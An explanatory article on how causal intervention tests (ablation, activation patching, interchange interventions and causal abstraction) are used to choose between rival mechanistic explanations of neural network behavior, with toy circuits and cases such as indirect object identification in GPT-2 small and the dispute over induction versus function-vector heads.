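# Causal intervention tests between rival mechanistic explanations of the same neural network behavior

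## Why interventions are needed to choose between two explanations

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by describing the computations inside it. A network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and an automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in them (the weights). Its developers can therefore see every number in the network and still not know what procedure it carries out. Researchers propose procedures and check them against the network, but sometimes two proposals fit its ordinary outputs equally well. To choose between them, a researcher can run a causal intervention test, which means changing something inside the network while it runs and comparing the new output with each proposal's prediction.

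*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, hypothesizing what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, researchers either divide the network differently or revise their explanation of the parts. This process only makes progress if wrong hypotheses fail their tests.

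Two explanations of the same behavior can predict different outputs on untested inputs, so it matters which one is right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that when two models have identical input–output behavior, one may rely on features that generalize and the other on a brittle shortcut. Such models perform equally well on the test set but differ when the inputs change.

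### Terms

A behavior is something measurable that a network does regularly on some set of inputs. For example, a language model (a network that predicts how a text continues) will usually put "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a bag to". The set of inputs is part of the definition, so an explanation of what happens on sentences like this one doesn't have to hold for other inputs.

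A component is a working part of the network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word mainly for neurons (single numbers in the vector that a layer outputs) and attention heads (units that move information from one position in the text to another), though one can also treat a whole layer as a component. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component outputs on a particular input. Unlike weights, activations vary from one input to the next. The network's computational graph has a node for every component and an arrow wherever the output of one feeds into another.

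A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts of a network compute which intermediate quantities to produce a behavior. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out the behavior. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two circuits can contain the same components and still differ in how those components exchange information. A circuit alone is a fairly thin explanation, because it shows where the computation happens but not what each part computes.

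Ablation means replacing a component's activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses its value on some other input. Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measuring how the output changes. Resampling ablation and patching are mechanically the same operation and differ mostly in purpose. Researchers use ablation to destroy the information a component carried, and patching to insert a particular piece of information and see where it ends up.

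Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure of such a change, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

Here m is the output the researcher measures, x is the input, z is the activation, z1 is its natural value and z2 is its replacement. The "do" means that the researcher forced the value. An indirect effect of zero means that the replacement did not change the output.

### A network with two inputs that always agree

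A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. In all the available data x1 equals x2, so the only observed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Component a carries x1 and component b carries x2. The output copies a, and nothing downstream uses b.

One researcher thinks that the output depends on x1, through a. Another thinks that it depends on x2, through b. Both predict 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), and both are right every time. More data of the same sort won't help, because the two hypotheses make the same prediction on every example that the data can contain. Some interventions do separate them:

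| What the researcher does | Prediction if x1 matters | Prediction if x2 matters | Actual output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run on (0, 0), change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run on (1, 1), change nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on (0, 0), set b to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run on (0, 0), copy in both a and b from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on (0, 0), copy in b from (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run on (1, 1), set b to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
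| Run on (0, 0), copy in a from (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows refute the x2 hypothesis. By the formula, patching b into the run on (0, 0) has an indirect effect of 0 − 0 = 0, and patching a has an indirect effect of 0 − 1 = −1.

The third and fourth rows are also interventions, but they don't help choose between the hypotheses. Setting b to zero when it is already zero changes nothing, and copying in both activations at once just recreates the run on (1, 1). A supporter of the x2 hypothesis could run those two experiments, watch the network do exactly what the hypothesis predicted, and report two passed intervention tests. An intervention can decide between two hypotheses only if they predict different outputs under it. The network's output can then match at most one of them, and if it matches neither, both are wrong.

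In this toy case, a researcher could also feed in (0, 1) without changing anything inside the network. Changing the input is an intervention, and Mueller and colleagues note that much early work in interpretability did only that. In a language model, though, both disputed quantities may be intermediate results computed from the same words, and there may be no sentence that changes one without the other. The researcher then has to change one of them inside the network. But the patched network holds a = 0 and b = 1 together, a combination that never occurs when it runs on the data, and how a trained network responds to such a combination can depend on accidents of training unrelated to the behavior.

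As long as x1 and x2 never differ, the x2 hypothesis predicts every output correctly, but it is still wrong about which input causes those outputs. This error leads to a wrong prediction for the input (0, 1), where the hypothesis predicts 1 and the network outputs 0.

One intervention that separates the two explanations may still not be enough, because both could be false. Suppose the network is changed to output 1 whenever either a or b is 1. It behaves as before on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Copying b from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) flips the output to 1, as the x2 hypothesis predicts. But when b is set to zero in the run on (1, 1), the x2 hypothesis predicts 0 and the network still outputs 1. A researcher who stopped after the first experiment would have accepted a false explanation, even though the test did separate it from its rival. Neither researcher had considered the true explanation,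 that either input alone is enough to make the output 1.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same point about components in general: an intervention can show that a component matters and still be consistent with several accounts of what it does. They describe a mouse experiment that needed two perturbations to distinguish between such accounts. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity by itself, both might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. This result alone doesn't show whether the silenced side recovered without help from the other. When they silenced both hemispheres,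 the activity did not return by the end of the delay. Either side can therefore hold the activity and restore it in the other, which makes the two sides partly redundant and coupled.

Researchers have built more systematic tests for neural networks on the same principle. In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes the same swap in the network and in a hypothesized algorithm and checks whether their outputs still agree. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents a method in which the researcher makes, at once, all the swaps that should be harmless under the hypothesis and checks whether the network still shows the behavior.

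### Same outputs, different procedure

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are intensionally equivalent if they also compute that output in the same way. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, an evaluation of causal scrubbing on small hand-built graphs, illustrates the difference with two sorting algorithms, quicksort and mergesort. Both return the same sorted list for any input list. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them. Quicksort picks one element, puts the smaller elements on one side and the larger on the other, and repeats this within each group.

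Mergesort and quicksort give the same output on every list, but their intermediate results differ. On the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort produces the sorted halves (1, 3) and (2, 4) before merging them. If we replace the first half with (7, 9), taken from a run on a list that begins 9, 7, the output becomes 2, 4, 7, 9. Quicksort with 3 as its first pivot splits the rest into (1, 2) and (4), and never produces (1, 3). A researcher who believed that a quicksort network was doing mergesort would look for an activation that carries the sorted first half, and would find none where the swap has the predicted effect.

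Swapping intermediate values can distinguish two explanations only if the hypothesis specifies those values. "This part of the network sorts the list" doesn't specify any, so two different sorting algorithms would both satisfy it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that this point is trivial in theory but easy to miss in practice, because when a function has one obvious algorithm, people tend to read that algorithm into the claim. Two explanations can also be equivalent on some inputs but not others. For example, "depends on x1" and "depends on x2" are equivalent on (0, 0) and (1, 1) but differ on (0, 1) and (1, 0). Implementations that match on the test set may behave very differently elsewhere, so an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

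Trained networks do differ like this. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock face). Some networks used an algorithm already known from earlier work, and others used a different one. The paper calls these the Clock and the Pizza. Small changes in the training settings or the starting weights, with the same training data, were enough to change which algorithm a network learned. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, so asking which explanation is right leads to the same difficulty as it did for the either-input network above.

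A single network can also have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits replicated the same behavior, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed as causal descriptions of the same network. So passing a test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would have passed. Even if we stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network well or lets people control it, we still have to choose when two accepted explanations give different predictions for an input that somebody cares about. It also isn't settled what should count as the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats detecting whether two models share an interpretation as an open problem, and offers an algorithm that estimates this without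 interpreting either model.

### How a verdict can be wrong

A test produces a false acceptance when a wrong hypothesis passes, as the x2 hypothesis did under the two useless interventions, and a false rejection when a correct hypothesis fails. Hu and colleagues describe one way a false rejection can happen. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect may then be too small to support a correct claim that the head matters.

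A score misranks two explanations when it rates the worse one above the better one. This doesn't depend on a pass mark, so it can happen even when both explanations would pass. Geng and colleagues define misranking for pairs of circuits of equal size. Let F be the faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the intact model's output when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. Let Q be the circuit's performance on unseen prompts, which in all but one of their tasks is the share of answers that match the intact model's. The score misranks circuits B and W if Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B). They measure Q under resampling ablation, so "better" means better at reproducing the model's answers under that intervention. The circuit with the higher Q could still not be the mechanism that the intact model uses.

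### Where wrong hypotheses come from

Some wrong hypotheses are honest errors. In one common error, a researcher trains a small classifier to decode some quantity from a network's activations, succeeds, and concludes that the network uses that quantity. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. In the toy network, anyone can read x2 from component b with perfect accuracy, but the output never depends on it. Barez and colleagues warn of another error, in which an analysis may identify a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behavior.

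Testers also build hypotheses they know to be false, to measure how often a test accepts them. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* starts from a graph with a known procedure, such as adding up the elements of a list, and changes the correct description to a false one, such as that the graph adds every other element. Geng and colleagues start from circuits that earlier researchers had identified and replace some components with the same number of others. They generate all of these candidates before scoring any and keep them whatever the score. This makes the error rates interpretable and also means nobody picked the candidates for their ability to pass.

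An explanation can be optimized to pass a test, even without cheating, when someone selects it for its score on that test. In automated circuit discovery, an algorithm usually searches the possible circuits of a given size for one with a high faithfulness score, and researchers then cite that score as evidence for the circuit. Adjusting a hypothesis by hand until it scores well is a slower version of the same process.

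Hypotheses found by search are the hardest case for a test. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5% of false hypotheses. An honest researcher with one false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing. Someone who tries 100 false hypotheses and keeps the best has a chance of 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, if the trials are independent. Candidate circuits overlap, so the trials usually aren't independent, and this lowers the figure. But a good search algorithm moves toward higher scores, so if some wrong circuits score above the right one, a better algorithm is more likely to find them. An error rate measured on honest mistakes or on a tester's random edits therefore doesn't apply to hypotheses found by search.

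A researcher can also keep the hypothesis fixed and search for interventions that it passes. The x2 hypothesis fails three of the five interventions in the table, but a supporter can hide these failures by reporting only the other two.

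## Ablation and activation patching: how the choice of intervention changes the verdict

Two researchers can ablate the same component of the same network to explain the same behavior and still reach opposite verdicts. They must each decide what to replace the component's activation with, which run to insert the replacement into, and how to score the output. Each of these decisions changes what the test measures.

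### A patching experiment, step by step

In the earlier example, a language model should continue "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a bag to" with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and have tried many of their methods on it, usually in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that takes three runs of the model.

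1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the original sentence and saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in a similar sentence with a different right answer. Here it is "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna handed a bag to", where the model should say "Tom".
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted sentence again but overwrites one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that component computes as usual.

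The usual score is a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a candidate next word before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is Anna's logit minus Tom's. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalized recovery is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

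A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. This patch closed three quarters of the gap.

The recovery score looks like a percentage, but it can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Barez and colleagues point out that its denominator, the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, can come close to zero, and that a patched run can overshoot the clean run or fall below the corrupted one. If the clean and corrupted runs gave 0.2 and 0.1, a patched value of 0.5 would be a recovery of 400%.

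A patch can also score well by damaging the model's computation. In the corrupted run, the logit for "Tom" is higher, so a patch that disrupts the computation enough to make the two names' logits equal moves the logit difference from −1 to 0. The formula gives this a recovery of 25%, although the patch added no information about Anna. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately for this reason. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

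The choice of corrupted sentence matters as much as the choice of score, because patching finds only the components that handle whatever differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds those that track the language. Someone who used only the first pair could conclude that a language-tracking component does nothing.

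### Restoring a behavior and breaking it

The patch above put clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Two small circuits show the difference. In both, components A and B equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The first circuit outputs A AND B, which is 1 only if both are 1. The second outputs A OR B, so either component alone is enough to make the output 1, as in the earlier network.

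| What the researcher does | Output of A AND B | Output of A OR B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, restore A | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, restore B | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run, corrupt A | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run, corrupt B | 0 | 1 |

In the OR circuit, a researcher who believes that A produces the behavior can restore A and recover 100% of it. A rival who believes that B produces it can restore B and get the same result. A third researcher, who thinks A is irrelevant, can corrupt A in the clean run and see no change. All three have reported their experiments accurately. In the AND circuit, corrupting A destroys the behavior, which makes A look essential, but restoring A recovers none of it, which makes A look useless.

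Barez and colleagues define scores for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the network's performance with the component ablated to its intact performance. Sufficiency is the ratio of its performance with everything else ablated to its intact performance. If we treat the gate as fixed, A has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1 in the OR circuit, and necessity 1 and sufficiency 0 in the AND circuit. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of components of the same size, because ablating enough of any network will damage it.

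Sufficiency is also weaker evidence when the component sits late in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the behavior, because that activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising finds only that neuron, while noising also finds the head and the representations of both words. A researcher who attributes the whole behavior to the neuron would therefore miss most of the mechanism despite a perfect recovery score.

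For whole circuits there are four versions of the test, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out side by side:

| Input | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behavior disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behavior returns |
| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behavior stays |
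| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The behavior stays absent |

The second and third rows both look like tests of sufficiency, but the second is easier to pass. When a researcher restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, later components outside the circuit also receive those activations and can help produce the answer. Ablating all the connections outside the circuit prevents this.

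### Backup components and self-repair

OR circuits turn up in trained language models. In the IOI task, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one, other heads, called backup name movers, do more of the copying, and the model often still answers correctly. This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which encourages redundancy.

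Self-repair can greatly shrink a measured effect. Suppose a head contributes 2 of the 3 points of logit difference on a prompt. Without self-repair, ablating it would leave 1 point, for a necessity of 0.67. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from McGrath and colleagues that later components make up about 70% of the loss. At that rate, the ablated model would keep 2.4 points and the measured necessity would be 0.2. The head's effect would still be visible, but a rival explanation that gave the head a minor role would fit the result quite well.

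*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads across several model families, using resampling ablation on ordinary text. The models compensated imperfectly for the ablation of many heads in later layers, so no fixed correction factor would recover a head's true contribution.

The backups are even harder to find, since removing one while the main heads are intact changes little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this for the eight backup heads that earlier researchers had documented in GPT-2 small. It ranks the heads twice, first by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model, and then by how much that effect grows once the three main name movers are removed. The first ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the second did so 94% of the time. A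 circuit that leaves out all eight backups could therefore easily pass a series of single ablations.

Self-repair has rival explanations. One is that a backup component stays idle until the main component fails. The other is that a later component opposes the main one all the time, and ablating the main one merely ends that opposition. A single ablation can't distinguish them because both predict that the later component will contribute more afterwards. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguished them in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by changing the main component gradually.

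The researchers asked four language models whether short statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on the statement towards their value on its partner, rather than deleting them. The contribution of later components would stay flat and then rise at some threshold if those components switched on, but would change in a straight line if they had been opposing the signal all along.

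The lines fitted well. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted two further steps, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation depending on the model. The two held-out steps lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted them equally well, but the result is evidence against a switch. The test covered only one true/false task, measured at a single word. In a further check on IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all of them opposing heads.

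A straight line describes how strongly a component responds, but not by what mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the mechanism in IOI and found two. After the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it. Negative heads, which normally lower that name's score, attend to it less and so lower its score less. Both changes raise the right name's score, so measuring the output alone would not distinguish the two kinds of repair.

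### Zeros, averages or another input's values

Researchers have disagreed about what should replace an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that earlier work used all three kinds of ablation. Chan and colleagues argue for resampling.

They first object that zeros and averages may be values the component never produces. An average of several typical activations can be quite untypical, just as the average position of points spread around a circle is its empty center. Training never constrained what the rest of the network does with such a value. Suppose a model that predicts quantities happens to give larger answers when one irrelevant component is set to its average. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low.

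The other complaint is that zero and mean ablation remove the variation in a module's output. Chan and colleagues imagine a network with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally relies on M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose M2 outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its mean is 0. Zero ablation and mean ablation then both set M2's output to 0, just as dropout does. M3 takes over, performance barely drops, and the hypothesis that M2 is irrelevant passes the test. Resampling ablation instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input, which has the wrong sign about half the time. Because the output is never 0, M3 does not take over, performance falls sharply, and the test correctly rejects the hypothesis.

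This is a good argument for resampling if the question is whether the intact network uses M2, but a weaker one if the question is whether the network needs M2. It doesn't need M2 when M3 is available, so zero ablation gives the right answer here. Resampling replaces one message with another, which changes the context in which the remaining components compute. In the IOI sentence, a head that should be irrelevant might now carry the name "Alice" from some other sentence. If the model then does badly, it may have lost something it needed, or the components the researcher left alone may be responding to the new name.

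Ahmad and colleagues make this objection quantitative, and apply it to all three methods. They express any replacement value v as a dose, λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's value on the input and its value on the partner input, and Δ is the partner's value minus the input's own. A dose λ of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the component its partner's value. Suppose a component has value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zero ablation gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which is well past the partner's value, so a researcher who meant to remove a signal has inserted an exaggerated opposite one. Replacing the component with a dataset average of 2 gives a dose of 0, as intended. But on another pair with values 2.6 and 2.4, the same average gives 2(2.5 − 2)/(−0.2) =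 −5. Resampling from an input where the component is 2.5 gives the first pair a dose of 0.5, which removes only half of the contrast. In all three methods, the dose depends on the data and varies from pair to pair.

The replacement value can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny network that outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The network was compiled from a known algorithm, so its mechanism is known. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on such networks because earlier researchers had scored their resampling-based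 results against a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that assumed resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

In a language model, zero ablation can destroy the information that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation over similar sentences preserves it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. A circuit found with zero ablation and one found with mean ablation may therefore not conflict, because they explain different tasks.

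### How far the scores and conclusions move

Miller and colleagues also varied the test while keeping the circuit fixed, using the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. In its original evaluation, that circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis the median was well over 100%. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every word position also gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit's specification. Some reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

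The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.5, or 70%. Dividing first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave much higher scores for the real circuit. Its scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even if the circuit doesn't behave like the model on many prompts.

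That work left open whether such differences matter for what researchers end up saying about a network. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this by crossing seven choices that go into finding a circuit:

- the objective that the search optimizes
- the type of ablation
- the kind of corrupted input
- the metric
- the threshold for including a connection
- the wording of the prompts
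- the random seed, which here selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the task. The other six left 15,840 combinations of options, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the inclusion rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, for example that the behavior depends on a few components in late layers. The study concerns the technical documentation that European law requires for high-risk AI systems, for which two competent analysts should file compatible accounts.

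Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, covering 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behavior to many components in early layers. The second most common, covering 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. Mahale tried six kinds of statement, for two audiences and at three levels of detail, and required that at least 80% of circuits support the same version. None passed, and the best, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

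Fixing one part of the method still leaves substantial disagreement. The disagreement rate was 59.4% with the metric fixed and 70.1% with the type of ablation fixed. Circuit size explains much of the remaining disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they identified, disagreement fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits, so the searches do find some structure. The remaining differences aren't just different descriptions of one mechanism, since agreement between circuits on which individual prompts they got right was barely above chance.

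These figures come from one model and one task, GPT-2 small on IOI, and a registered replication on a second model had not yet been run. The inclusion rule rejected over half of the combinations, very unevenly, so one metric supplied 52% of the surviving circuits although the design gave it 25%. The grid also counts every combination equally, whereas researchers favor some, so 73.2% is not the chance that two actual laboratories would disagree. It is also not a rate of misranking, because measuring that requires knowing which of two circuits is better. It does show that a researcher who wanted to attribute the behavior to early layers, or to late ones, could find many defensible settings that support that conclusion.

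### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Ablation has nonetheless changed the verdict in at least one real dispute, which concerns in-context learning. This is a language model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model will continue with "small". Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as the cause.

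An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text, the head raises the score of "Potter" after the next "Harry". Function-vector (FV) heads instead carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". If a researcher extracts this representation and adds it to a run without useful examples, the model often performs the task anyway.

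The case for induction heads came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which found that in small models these heads appeared at the same point in training as in-context learning, and that ablating them impaired it. The paper was cautious about what ablation could show, since removing most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. This was probably because the damage hurt ordinary prediction, leaving more words for in-context learning to predict. The effect of removing several heads together also differed from the sum of their separate effects.

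Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and FV heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviors and took the top 2% on each score as the induction heads and the FV heads. They then replaced the output of each head with its average, for increasing numbers of heads, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that had not been used to identify the FV heads. Each prompt contained ten worked examples.

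In the first round, removing FV heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads still did more than removing random heads. Taken alone, that result supports a role for both, but the two groups are not cleanly separated. Few heads were in the top 2% on both scores, and in seven of the models none were, yet the typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating more of the top induction heads therefore removes more FV heads too.

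Suppose someone ablates ten induction heads, two of which are also FV heads, and accuracy falls by 20 points. If ablating each FV head lowers accuracy by 10 points and ablating the other eight heads has no effect, the two shared heads account for the whole drop, but the experimenter would attribute it to induction.

In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt therefore excluded the shared heads. When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by FV score, and when they ablated FV heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still hurt it badly. The pattern held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or another head's output instead of an average.

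The two sides had also been measuring different things. The 2022 work scored in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th word of a text than the 50th. On that score, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing FV heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for accuracy on the example-based tasks. The earlier researchers had mostly studied small models using the word-prediction score, so most of their observations can still be correct, but the conclusions drawn from them about how larger models learn tasks from examples do not hold.

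The second round also has a weakness. It removes the induction heads but keeps the best FV heads, so if the two mechanisms can compensate for each other, as in an OR circuit, induction would look unnecessary even though the intact model uses it. The parallel experiment, which removes the FV heads but keeps the best induction heads, reduces this concern because the induction heads could not make up for the loss, but it can't rule out that they contribute partially.

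Ablating a finished model also reveals little about how its mechanisms developed. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training and saw many FV heads start out with high induction scores that later declined, and never the reverse. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the FV mechanism. To test this, they propose suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop. They also consider whether FV heads combine induction with something else. If so, FV heads with little induction should matter less, but removing those heads did great damage.

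A later study, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), revisits the question in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters trained under four regimes. It zeroes the output of the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and compares the drop in few-shot performance with the drop from zeroing equally many random heads. This comparison is closer to Yin and Steinhardt's first round than to their second. If zeroing the induction heads causes a larger drop, the difference could again come from heads that belong to both groups, because neither condition separates them out.

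## Interchange interventions between rival algorithms

The dispute over induction heads was about which components matter, but two researchers can also agree on the component and disagree about what it computes. Ablation does little to settle such a disagreement, because both expect the behavior to suffer when the component is removed. For an interchange intervention, each researcher first writes their explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then uses it to predict the network's output after any given swap of activations.

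### One swap, made twice

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, AA BB and AB AC are both "yes", and AA BC is "no". An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1) and whether the second pair matches (Y2), then answers "yes" if Y1 and Y2 are equal.

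Suppose a researcher thinks that a network uses this algorithm and that a certain group of neurons carries Y2. The test needs a base input, say AA BC, and a source input, say CA BB.

1. The researcher runs the network on the source and saves the activations of those neurons.
2. The researcher runs the network on the base, overwrites the neurons with the saved activations, and reads the output.
3. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm. Y1 keeps its value from the base (match) and Y2 takes its value from the source (match), so the algorithm outputs "yes".
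4. The swap counts as a success if the network also outputs "yes".

The correct answer is "no" for both the base and the source, so a network that repeated its answer to either input would fail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that the intervention on the network is ordinary activation patching. A patching experiment measures how much the output changes, whereas here the algorithm has already predicted what the output should be.

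Let A(b, Z←s) be the algorithm's output on base b when variable Z has its value from source s, and N(b, Z←s) the network's output after the corresponding swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two are equal:

IIA = (number of pairs with N(b, Z←s) = A(b, Z←s)) / (number of pairs tested)

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA computed only on such pairs is the rate at which the network and the algorithm give the same answer without intervention.

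### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree under all such swaps, including swaps of several variables at once from different sources. The formal condition is

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

where i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. One can intervene in the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm, and both routes must lead to the same place.

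For a small network, this can be checked on every combination of inputs. Geiger and colleagues set a small network's weights by hand to carry out the hierarchical equality algorithm. With three possible objects there are 3^4 = 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 when Y1 and Y2 come from different sources. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

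Researchers can't test a language model on every input, and an algorithm usually agrees with the model only partially. The theory therefore has an approximate version, in which the researcher also chooses how to compare two outcomes, how often each intervention occurs in the test, and how to reduce the results to one number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts two outcomes as either equal or not and takes the average, though a researcher could report the worst case instead. When researchers compare rival algorithms, the choice of how often each intervention occurs matters most, because it determines which swaps are averaged.

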